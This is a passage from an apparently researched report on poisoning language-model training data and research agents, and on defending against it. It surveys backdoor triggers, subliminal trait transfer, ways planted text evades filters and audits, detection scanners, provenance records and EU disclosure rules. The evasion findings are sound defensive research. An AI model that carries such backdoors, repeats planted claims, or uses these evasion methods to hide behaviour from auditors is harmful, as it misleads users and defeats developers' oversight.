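Hu and colleagues argue that their more effective planted documents, which were ordinary prose, contain little that signature and anomaly filters could detect. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running a filter on the documents.

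The trigger may also be missing from the corpus, as in the concealed attack of Wallace and colleagues. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can work in pretraining too, with models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. They planted less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and from these the model learned to link a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the corpus.

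To measure the link, the team checked whether each token of the response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so for a model that had never seen the planted text, each token would pass by luck about 0.04% of the time (20/49,136). In a test with four secret responses of five tokens each, the largest model passed so often that the probability of this happening by luck was about 1 in 10^55. This is overwhelming evidence that the model had learned something from the planted text. The model still might not write the response, because a token can be among the 20 most likely without being the one the model picks.

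The planted samples in *Winter Soldier* were mostly jumbled words, and a quality classifier rated all of them as low quality, so the paper is not evidence that such text gets past filters. The method also depends on knowing how the target model splits text into tokens, and the paper did not test whether the link survives post-training.

A trait can pass from one model to another through unrelated text, an effect called *subliminal learning*. Draganov and colleagues instructed a model to favour a subject, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They removed answers that referred to the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models often named the subject as their favourite, while models trained on a clean version of the data almost never did.

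The table shows how often GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, named the favoured subject after the team applied different defences to the data. Random deletion is included only for comparison with the real defences. The judge knew the attack method and the subject.

| Favoured subject | Random 10% deleted | Judge's finds deleted | All answers paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
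| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Paraphrasing clearly weakened some of the preferences, but most were still strong.

The filters could hardly tell planted data from clean data. The word-frequency filter flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of the planted examples and 3.6% of the clean ones. A judge model given no information about the attack flagged at most 1.2% of the planted examples, against 7.8% of the clean ones. A judge told about the attack flagged up to 5.8% of the planted examples, a figure that is low partly because the team had used the same judge model to screen the data while making it. But a classifier trained on labelled examples of the planted text also stopped only one of the four preferences in a smaller model.

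This attack needs much more planted text than an outsider could put on the web. The team used datasets made up entirely of planted examples, except when testing smaller shares. In those tests, success depended on the percentage of planted examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. The attack therefore mainly threatens developers who fine-tune on someone else's datasets.

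In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) took a fine-tuning dataset of 1,000 problems with written-out reasoning and altered the reasoning in ten of them, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged. The ten problems were about chemistry, but the resulting model recommended a particular privacy service in 69% of its answers about online privacy. Checking the dataset's final answers for errors would not have exposed the change.

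After fine-tuning, the model also scored at least 10 percentage points higher on three mathematics and science tests, which would give a developer a reason to adopt the dataset. The gain probably came from the reasoning examples as a whole, not from the ten altered ones.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested two filters on 100 planted and 100 clean examples. A perplexity threshold that removed 15% of the planted examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, slightly worse than deleting at random. The second filter used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the reasoning for consistency, and it caught 4% of the planted examples while flagging 2% of the clean ones. With a looser threshold, it flagged 14% of the clean examples and caught 18% or 41% of the planted ones, depending on how the team had inserted the planted material.

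In the corpus of a billion documents, a filter that caught 4% of planted documents and wrongly flagged 2% of clean ones would find ten planted documents and raise 20 million false alarms. Rates from so few reasoning examples are weak evidence about web pages, but they show how far a real filter can fall short of 99%.

### Why ordinary tests show nothing

If planted text gets through, ordinary tests of the trained model are unlikely to reveal its effect, as Hu and colleagues found. After pretraining, their poisoned and clean models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% and 58.3% respectively on five general benchmarks. After post-training, the poisoned models took the planted action in 0.0% of responses on a separate set of command-line tasks. Because none of these tests contained the trigger, running them more often would not have revealed the planted behaviour.

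*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that finding a trigger through ordinary testing requires guessing it. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token triggers. Methods that look for backdoors directly have to narrow that search or avoid it.

### Probes on internal activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses them to estimate whether the model is in a particular state, such as being about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which probes detected, with an AUROC above 99%, that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50%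 is no better than guessing. The result held even when the examples used to build the probe had nothing to do with the trigger.

A probe's AUROC does not give its false-alarm rate, which depends on the score at which the operator chooses to raise an alarm. If triggered requests are very rare, even a good probe may raise mostly false alarms. A probe also reacts only when the trigger is in the input. It can monitor a model in use if the operator has access to the activations, but it cannot reveal a trigger that nobody has entered.

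### Reconstructing the trigger

*Trigger reconstruction* means searching for an input that sets off the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests this on about 800 backdoored models built for the study, each with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

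Three methods that use the weights to improve a guess step by step never recovered the trigger. They instead found *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to drop its safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor. A string that makes a suspect model misbehave is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless it fails on comparable clean models. However, many of the poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak, which Hughes and colleagues consider a useful warning sign.

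A much simpler method worked in every case where the backdoor itself worked. The team tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the true trigger, on roughly 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. Including the true trigger is fair when it is a single token, since a defender could try the whole vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion two-token candidates, too many to try, so for longer triggers the result shows only that a defender could confirm a good guess.

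The trigger may also be a circumstance, such as a date, that many wordings can express. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internals to work back from a known bad action to the circumstance that causes it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its trigger, which requires the ability to retrain the model.

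### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

Researchers at Microsoft narrow the search by getting the model to repeat its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise planted examples more strongly than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these repeat training examples, including planted ones.
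2. It picks out strings that recur across the outputs.
3. It scores each string by its effect inside the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

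The scanner found 36 of 41 (87.8%) backdoors that produced a fixed reply, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of raising no false alarms on them (0.8^13). The rate matters because most downloadable models are presumably clean. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 11 false alarms for each backdoor it found.

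Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners on four families of models with fixed-reply backdoors. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted reply instead of the trigger, found 43% to 92% of the backdoors in three families and did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth. ICLScan found 0% to 67%, and had to be given the planted behaviour. The Microsoft scanner found 67% to 100%. The team that built the Microsoft scanner ran these comparisons, which cover only 6 or 12 poisoned models per family.

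The Microsoft scanner generates its candidates without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour, but its last step needs a suitable measure of change. For the code backdoors, the team counted security flaws. Someone would have to devise a different measure for a backdoor that subtly slants a model's advice.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so it does not work on a commercial model that customers can reach only over the internet. It also depends on the model having memorised the planted data, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of this when they tried the scanner on their own backdoored model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Because the scanner looks for triggers in training text that the model repeats,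 it would probably miss a trigger that was never in that text, as in *Winter Soldier*.

### Comparing a suspect model with another one

Many downloadable models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, so an auditor can look at what the fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on a 4-billion-parameter model. The best one translates differences in the weights into ranked lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the planted behaviour was among the first ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to read the lists and decide what stands out.

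Someone who expects such an audit can evade it. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that one change to the training hid their backdoors from comparisons of outputs or activations, while other changes hid them from comparisons of weights. No single detection method worked against both kinds of change. The researchers also trained control models that saw the trigger but always gave normal answers. Some apparent detections appeared in these controls too, so those signals came from fine-tuning in general rather than from a backdoor. A study without such controls could easily mistake them for evidence of a backdoor.

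Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model that they assume to be clean, which doesn't have to be the suspect model's exact base model. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. Because the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, the fine-tuned model can't learn the backdoor, and the difference grows on prompts close to the trigger in meaning. An auditor reads the prompts with the largest differences for clues.

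The team ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way for each suspect model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the rankings for four backdoors with triggers based on meaning scored 0.62 to 0.78, compared with 0.18 to 0.31 for a random order. The ranking for a backdoor with an arbitrary string as its trigger scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The team included a few groups because they were close to the triggers, so a real audit could be harder.

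### Audits through conversation

A *red team* is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and an automated one uses a language model to question the system. This is the only approach described here that customers of a closed commercial model can use. Draganov and colleagues tried it on models with a planted preference for Reagan, using Petri, a tool in which one model questions the model being tested and another judges the conversation. Petri gave these models about the same scores as a clean one.

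Asking the suspected model directly about its favourite things worked better. A judge flagged something as off in 100% of the evaluations of poisoned models, but also in 30% of those of the clean model. Direct questions worked much less well on models whose preference appeared only after a trigger. This kind of audit can therefore expose a preference that is always present, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

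### Backdoors planted in pretraining

The table brings together the access each method needs and its main result.

| Method | Access needed | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations during a triggered request | AUROC above 99% | Depend on the chosen threshold |
| Trying candidate triggers (Hughes and colleagues) | The model, the behaviour of concern and a list containing the trigger | Found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked | Some jailbreaks can look like triggers |
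| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 36 of 41 fixed replies, 5 of 6 code backdoors | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Comparing weights (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Weights of the suspect and its base | Relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | No rate, as an auditor interprets the words |
| Matching activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights of the suspect and a clean model | Ranked relevant prompts well above chance | No rate, as an auditor interprets the ranking |
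| Direct questions (Draganov and colleagues) | Conversation | 100% for a preference without a trigger | 30% for a clean model |

In all these studies, researchers inserted the behaviour after pretraining. The same is true of the language models in TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes test models fine-tuned from a Llama 2 chat model. The tests are therefore most relevant to someone who downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned, and are much weaker evidence about a model that learned a backdoor from a wiki page or a comment.

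Detection could well be harder if the planted text was in the pretraining corpus, because the base model already has the backdoor and comparing it with its fine-tuned version may show nothing. Comparing with a model from another developer avoids this problem only if that developer's corpus did not contain the same planted pages, and many developers use Common Crawl.

The Microsoft scanner could also lose some of its advantages when a backdoor is planted during pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned their models until they stopped improving, which gives a model many chances to memorise a small dataset. In pretraining, a model may see a planted document only once among billions. The scanner also benefits because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. But Souly and colleagues found that near-matches mostly stop working after further clean training, and a model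 backdoored early in pretraining still has a lot of clean training ahead.

These are only reasons for doubt. A direct test would run the detectors on models with backdoors planted in pretraining and on clean models trained in the same way. Hu and colleagues have published the code for building such models, but training them from scratch takes far more compute than the fine-tuning that detection research has relied on.

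## Recording where training text came from

A developer who cannot recognise planted text can still remove it if they know its source. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a model judge that had been told about the attack could hardly tell planted answers from ordinary ones, but someone who knew which dataset the planted answers came from could have dropped the whole set. This requires *provenance*, a record of where each piece of data came from, when someone collected it and what happened to it afterwards. The training-data summaries that EU law now requires are much too coarse for this purpose.

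### What a useful record holds

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends recording where data came from in an append-only ledger, to which people can add entries but not alter old ones unnoticed. Anyone who changes a piece of data signs the change, and the new version gets its own entry. Software checks the database's certificate before each training run and stops the run if the check fails.

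For text from the web, a useful entry has at least six parts:

| Part of the entry | Use once someone finds planted text |
|---|---|
| Source address | Leads to other documents from the same site |
| Time of collection | Shows whether the planted text was live at that time |
| Revision and author, where known | Lead to other edits by the same account |
| Checksum | Finds exact copies and exposes later changes |
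| Licence | Shows whether the developer may share the text with investigators |
| Every later transformation | Connects rewritten text to its source |

The agencies accept that developers sometimes have to delete old material, which conflicts with a ledger that only grows. A developer can resolve this by deleting the text but keeping its ledger entry. Without the entry, nobody could later work out which finished models were trained on the deleted text.

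### Following one wiki paragraph

Suppose someone plants a sentence in the lighthouse article, and a snapshot copies revision 500 of the page. The record of the sentence's origin can be lost at several points before the sentence reaches a model.

A wiki page's revision number doesn't always identify who wrote a particular sentence, because it refers to a version of the whole article, and the account attached to it belongs to whoever saved that version. If one person added the sentence at revision 480 and another corrected a comma at revision 500, a record of revision 500 alone would list the wrong account. Finding the right one requires comparing versions in the page's full history.

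Extraction then strips the wiki's formatting, so the paragraph no longer matches the checksum of the original page. The record needs a new checksum, along with the name, version and settings of the extraction program.

Deduplication can leave a planted paragraph with a misleading source address. Other websites copy Wikipedia articles, and a pipeline that finds two nearly identical versions may keep the copy and discard the original. The paragraph then appears to come from a site that the attacker never touched. Keeping the addresses of discarded versions prevents this.

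The link between training text and its source is easiest to lose when a model rewrites the text. If a model turns a paragraph into questions and answers, neither a checksum nor a search for the original wording will trace them back to it. The software has to attach the paragraph's identifier to each new item, or several identifiers if the model drew on several pages.

Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles supplied about 2.4 billion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining mix (0.04% of 5.9 trillion), and question-and-answer sets made from Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion tokens of midtraining data. A developer who removed only the original articles would leave more than half of the Wikipedia-derived text in place.

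Finally, mixing software shuffles the documents, repeats some of them and joins them into long sequences. The record should include how many copies of the paragraph went into training and at which stage, because the stage largely determines how much a repair will cost.

### What a record cannot establish

A complete record can prove that a certain account wrote that a white lighthouse is green, and that nobody has altered the sentence since, but it can't show whether the sentence is true. Similarly, the NSA guidance says that *content credentials*, signed metadata that travels with a file, help someone judge whether the file is authentic but not whether its contents are true.

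Some parts of a record are more reliable than others. A crawler records the address and the time of its visit directly, but it can only copy the author's name and the publication date from the page, where the site's owner can write anything.

### Weighting text by trust

Hu and colleagues suggest that developers should prefer trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight. On a wiki, a developer could judge how far to trust an edit by how long it has stood, whether an experienced editor has reviewed it, and the account's other activity.

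A lower weight makes a document less likely to enter the training data. If new accounts planted 1,000 documents, halving the weight of text from new accounts would leave about 500 of them, twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor. Cutting the weight to a tenth would leave about 100, which was too few in their tests, but it would also discard nine-tenths of what honest newcomers wrote. A smaller reduction would keep more of that text but may not prevent the backdoor.

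Edit age is the easiest signal to compute, but a planted sentence can also stay in place for a long time if nobody notices it. An account history is harder to fake because it takes time and many ordinary edits, though a patient attacker can build one. Review is probably the best of these signals because a person has looked at the text. But reviewers can miss an edit that looks valid and affects only what a machine learns.

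All of these signals favour large communities. If editors have reviewed 90% of articles on a major-language wiki but only 20% on a small-language one, a rule that accepts only reviewed articles would discard most of the smaller language's wiki. Graf and colleagues warn that planted text can more easily come to dominate a language with little text online, so the languages that would lose the most text under a strict rule may also need the most protection. A developer could set a separate threshold for each language, or pay speakers to review the text. Waiting longer costs less, but it only helps if someone reads the pages in the meantime.

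The NSA guidance calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and recommends consensus instead, which means accepting only what appears on many separate websites. Carlini and colleagues suggested the same approach for images. Developers would have to count the websites before deduplication, because deduplication deletes the copies they need to count.

Requiring consensus has a serious drawback for text, because it can exclude valuable information that appears on only one site, such as a forum's instructions for repairing a discontinued machine or a wiki's record of a village's oral history. It might also accept a false claim posted in comments on thousands of sites. The method works best against an attacker who controls a few sites, and poorly against the mass commenting that Graf and colleagues describe.

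Neither Hu and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues tested source weighting. Their proposals are plausible, but neither group estimates how much planted text the weighting would stop or how much useful knowledge a model would lose.

### Recalling a bad source

Once someone identifies a bad source, a developer with good records can use its address, account and date to find other suspect documents. The developer can then use the transformation entries to find text made from those documents, and the training logs to find models trained on any of this material. The search also has to cover models built on top of those models, because they can inherit the planted behaviour.

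Removing the documents protects only future models. The surest way to repair a finished model is to retrain it from scratch on a clean corpus. An option that takes less compute is to go back to a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved during training, that predates the model's exposure to any planted text.

How much retraining a checkpoint saves depends on when the planted text entered training. If 250 planted documents sit at random positions in a pretraining corpus, the first comes on average 0.4% of the way through (1/251), so the developer has to repeat almost everything. If the planted text entered only in midtraining, the developer can return to the checkpoint from the end of pretraining. For Olmo 3, that would preserve 5.9 trillion of about 6 trillion training tokens, or 98%, and the developer would repeat only midtraining and later stages. Without a record of which stage used the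 source, the developer could not know that this shorter repair was possible.

The remaining option is corrective training, which had mixed results in the tests from 2025 and 2026. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened a backdoor by training directly against its behaviour. General fine-tuning on clean data also weakened the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues tested, but it made the planted action more common in the largest agent that Hu and colleagues built.

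Finding the planted documents improves the developer's odds of correcting the model, because the documents often reveal both the trigger and the planted behaviour. The developer can then train against that specific behaviour and measure the result. The evidence that targeted correction works is still thin, because Souly and colleagues tested it on one harmless behaviour in two models.

A low success rate afterwards may also mean that the model still has the behaviour but has stopped showing it. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports a similar problem with *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. Attackers have extracted information that a model had supposedly unlearned. A developer should therefore test a repaired model with both the exact trigger and variations on it.

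### Tracing a behaviour to its documents

Sometimes a developer notices the bad behaviour first and has to find the documents that caused it. The simplest method is to search the corpus for the trigger or the planted response. This fails if the planted text never contained them, as in the concealed attack of Wallace and colleagues, or if a model rewrote the text.

*Influence functions* estimate how a model's output would change if one training document had counted for more. For a document *d* and an output *y*, the usual approximation is:

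influence of *d* on *y* ≈ −g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Each *g* is a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on that text would change if each weight changed slightly. *H* is a table of how those effects depend on one another. A strongly negative result means that counting the document more heavily in training would reduce the model's error on *y*, making that output more likely. For a model with a billion weights, *H* has a billion times a billion entries, so practical methods have to approximate it.

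Planted documents are also redundant. Souly and colleagues found that 250 and 500 planted documents both created a working backdoor, so removing any one of 500 would change almost nothing. Its individual influence may be too small to stand out among billions of documents. Provenance records could help, because a developer could add up the influence of all documents from one account, site or week and look for groups that stand out. This is an inference from how the method works and has not been tested.

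NIST describes *poison forensics*, which traces an attack noticed in a deployed model to the training examples responsible. NIST also cites a proof that investigators cannot distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary pattern in the data without assuming something about the attack. Tracing therefore needs a starting clue, such as a known trigger.

NIST gives no success rates for poison forensics, and it notes that most of the backdoor defences it reviews are designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers. Its taxonomy is good evidence that tracing methods exist, but not that they would find 250 poisoned documents in a language model's pretraining corpus.

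### Official guidance

Both US documents treat provenance as one of several defenses. NIST recommends checking downloads against published checksums and filtering the data, but warns that planted text in a large corpus may be very hard to detect. It also advises designing applications on the assumption that the model may be untrustworthy. The NSA guidance calls web-scale filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and gives no precise method for it.

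The NSA guidance also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Such a certificate does not cover planted text that nobody has found. Buyers learn more from the filter descriptions and test results that the guidance also recommends requesting from suppliers.

Two pieces of its advice are poorly suited to dormant instructions. The first is to add clean data until it outnumbers the planted examples and the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that extra clean data mixed in with the planted text barely changed the number of documents a backdoor needed. The second is to treat abrupt changes in performance as the more likely sign of an attack and slow changes as ordinary drift, but a backdoor causes neither until its trigger appears.

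The guidance also says that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it until better trust infrastructure exists. A company fine-tuning a small model could follow this advice, but a developer of general-purpose models would struggle to, since most pretraining text comes from web crawls.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks that poison training data (European Commission, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this duty covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Training on web data does not by itself bring a general chatbot under the duty. A draft European standard, *prEN 18282*, sets out technical and organisational measures for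 high-risk systems.

The duty does not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Providers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the summary must contain, including the large public datasets used, the names of the crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of the domains scraped. Providers must update the summary every six months if further training changes its contents, or sooner if the change is significant. The fine for failing to publish is up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

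These summaries can help with a recall. If investigators find planted text in a public dataset, anyone can check which providers list that dataset. The collection period can also rule out a live page as the source. Anthropic's crawling period for Claude Opus 5 began in March 2024, so its crawler could not have picked up a sentence that an editor deleted in 2023. The sentence could still have come from an older snapshot or a public dataset.

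But the lawmakers wrote the rule mainly so that copyright holders and others could exercise their rights, and a list of domains is a poor tool for tracing planted text. A whole wiki appears as a single entry, with no record of pages, revisions or checksums, and an obscure blog with a planted comment is probably among the 90% of domains that the provider need not name.

Regulators can ask for information that the public doesn't see. The Yicai article reports that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August.

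### What laboratories disclose

The number of public summaries of training content grew quickly as enforcement approached. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The team later counted 80, as reported in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, though the lab found many problems with vague and incomplete information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

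The quality varies even within one document. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scores the general section of Anthropic's summary at 48 out of 100 for clarity and 74 for completeness. These scores measure how well the company filled in the form and don't assess its data protection.

The form has a field for whether a model is a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, which helps in tracing inherited behaviour. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model is neither, so it did not start from an older model's weights. Text written by older models could still have carried planted claims into its training data. The same summary covers all later releases of GPT-6 Astra, which makes it harder to tell which release first used a particular source.

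Comparing companies takes some effort. Maynard, who collects their summaries on a personal blog, notes that there is no central register and that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft each publish differently.

The Allen Institute for AI goes much further by releasing the Olmo 3 data, so outsiders can search it for planted text and measure what the filters remove. Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can study the same sources and filters, though nobody has measured how much this helps them. A developer worried about this could keep the detailed records private and let an independent auditor search them after an incident.

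## Protecting systems that read live pages

Provenance records cover text that a developer collected before training. A system with web search also reads pages that nobody at the company has seen. Defences against planted instructions have improved a great deal, but in 2026 tests of one leading model, attack success rates still ranged from under 1% to over 50%, depending on the task and the attacker. Planted claims are harder to stop because an agent that repeats a page's claims is doing what its user asked.

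### How text on a page becomes an instruction

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A well-built database program treats anything entered as a customer's name as data, so a command typed there won't run. A language model has no separate channel for data, so whether it acts on a sentence depends on what it learned in post-training, mostly from examples in which a request is followed by a helpful response. A request in the middle of a web page can look much like the requests in those examples.

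Developers cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction it fetches, because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions from a page, such as the installation guide on a program's website. The model has to distinguish the steps that serve the user's request from instructions planted for someone else's purposes, which may be on the same page.

A planted claim, such as the one about the green lighthouse, doesn't depend on this confusion at all.

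### Research agents that repeat planted claims

*Deep-research agents* split a question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether all that searching protects the agents from a single bad page. They tested three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions in 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software, investments and how to cancel a subscription.

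User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page, such as a forum thread or video, that the agent retrieved for more than one question.

The team ran software between the agent and the search engine, so they didn't have to change anything on the web. The software checked the search results for one chosen page per topic. When that page appeared, the software added a short sentence recommending a product or service that doesn't exist. When it didn't appear, the agent received ordinary results, and the invented name never turned up in the report. Every mention of the name therefore came from the planted sentence.

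| System | Runs in which the sentence reached the agent | Reports naming the product, out of those runs | Reports naming the product, out of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two and is the one that matters to a person asking a question. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as a share of the generated reports, but in the detailed results that range covers only the runs in which the sentence reached the agent. In July 2026, Triedman told Indicator, an outlet that covers digital investigations, that the success rate was 20% to 40%, which fits the figures for all runs.

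In these tests the agents saw only the short extract that search engines show under each result, so one added sentence was a large part of what they read from a page. The planted text still had an effect when the team gave the agents complete forum threads, where it made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything retrieved. The name appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports from runs in which the agents retrieved the planted text, or 18% to 31% of all reports. This test altered three pages per topic instead of one, so its totals aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

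OmniThink was the least affected, probably because it passes on only the passages that best match the section it is writing, which sometimes excluded the planted text. Results also varied by topic. Searches about weight-loss supplements almost never returned the same user-written page twice, which gave an attacker little to alter. Reports on investments seldom named the invented cryptocurrency even when the planted sentence reached the agent. The team suspects that models are more likely to treat an unknown currency as suspicious than an unknown roadside-assistance firm.

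After moderators of supplement forums reported similar attacks, the team ran Co-STORM on 460 more questions, adapted from real forum posts about supplements. Planted text reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 reports (10%) recommended a compound that does not exist. The rate in the main test was much higher, at 31%, apparently because its questions were less varied and more of them led to the altered pages. When the planted text did reach the agent, it worked about as often as in the main test.

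### How far the results reach

The team could not test commercial agents end to end. Those agents search from the companies' own servers, where outsiders cannot alter the results, and the team considered the only alternative, posting false recommendations on the public web, unethical. Instead, the team counted citations to user-generated pages, which made up 623 of the 5,157 citations (12.1%) in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research and three of the 748 (0.4%) in reports from OpenAI Deep Research. The Gemini figure shows that the product uses pages that strangers can edit, but it does not show that the product would repeat what they plant there. The low OpenAI figure does not rule out influence from such pages, since an agent can be influenced by a page it reads but does not cite.

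All three open systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model far from the best available in 2026. A stronger model might flag a product that only one comment mentions, but it might also write a more convincing recommendation for that product.

The exposure figures are for pages that the team already knew the agents tended to retrieve, so an edit to an arbitrary page would reach far fewer reports. The simulation also assumed that the text stayed online long enough for a search engine to index it. Moderators on a well-moderated forum might remove it before then, and the team did not measure how often they would.

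### Defences against planted claims

The simplest defence is to stop reading pages that anyone can edit. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov blocked eight large platforms, including Reddit and Wikipedia, and reran Co-STORM on all 176 questions. The agent did not search for replacements, so it used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. A model that graded the reports on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth gave them an average of 4.26 out of 5, compared with 4.30 before.

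Despite those favourable numbers, the team counts blocking as a defence that damages the reports, and argues that the grades mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes. A fluent report on cancelling a subscription could score well without the one forum post in which a customer explains what worked. The objection is reasonable, but it means that nobody has measured the real loss. An operator could measure it by asking people who know a subject to compare reports with and without the blocked sites. For medical questions, where official sources are good and mistakes can do serious harm, blocking may be worthwhile even if the loss is large. The block covers only the listed platforms, and many smaller forums and comment sections also accept text from strangers.

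A less restrictive approach is to keep the sites and screen each piece of text. The team compared 300 extracts containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones of the same length, using three measures of how predictable the wording was. The planted text was more fluent than what real people had written, so a filter that discards clumsy text would have removed genuine comments and kept the planted ones. Discarding fluent text instead would not help much. The best of the three measures had an AUROC of 0.675, where 0.5 is guessing, and the filter would also remove comments from people who write well.

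A language model could instead read each extract and look for signs of manipulation. The team calculated that screening only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and screening every page would add 33% to 61%, but it reported no detection rate. A smaller, purpose-built classifier would use less compute, but its developers would need labelled examples of planted and honest comments, and the team knows of no such collection. Honest people also recommend products, so false alarms would flag the comments that make forums useful.

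Finally, the team checked whether the finished report reveals the attack. They compared each poisoned report with the report that the same system wrote for the same question without planted text. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, these pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80, so the poisoned reports did not stand out. This baseline is lenient because it pairs reports on different questions, and two clean reports on the same question would presumably be more alike. Even a perfect comparison would be hard to use, because an operator who suspects a report has no clean version to compare it with.

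The remaining defence is to check the claims themselves. The team recommends agents that draw on more varied sources and verify them, but did not build one. Requiring every recommended product to appear in a second, independent source would have caught the invented products. This rule would be less effective against a real company that pays for favourable comments on many sites, and it would exclude good advice that only one person has written down.

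### When an assistant saves what it read

When an assistant saves a planted claim to memory and recalls it in later, unrelated tasks, the claim may also look more trustworthy than it did on the page. Microsoft explained in a February 2026 report that an assistant treats a planted memory like one of the user's own preferences.

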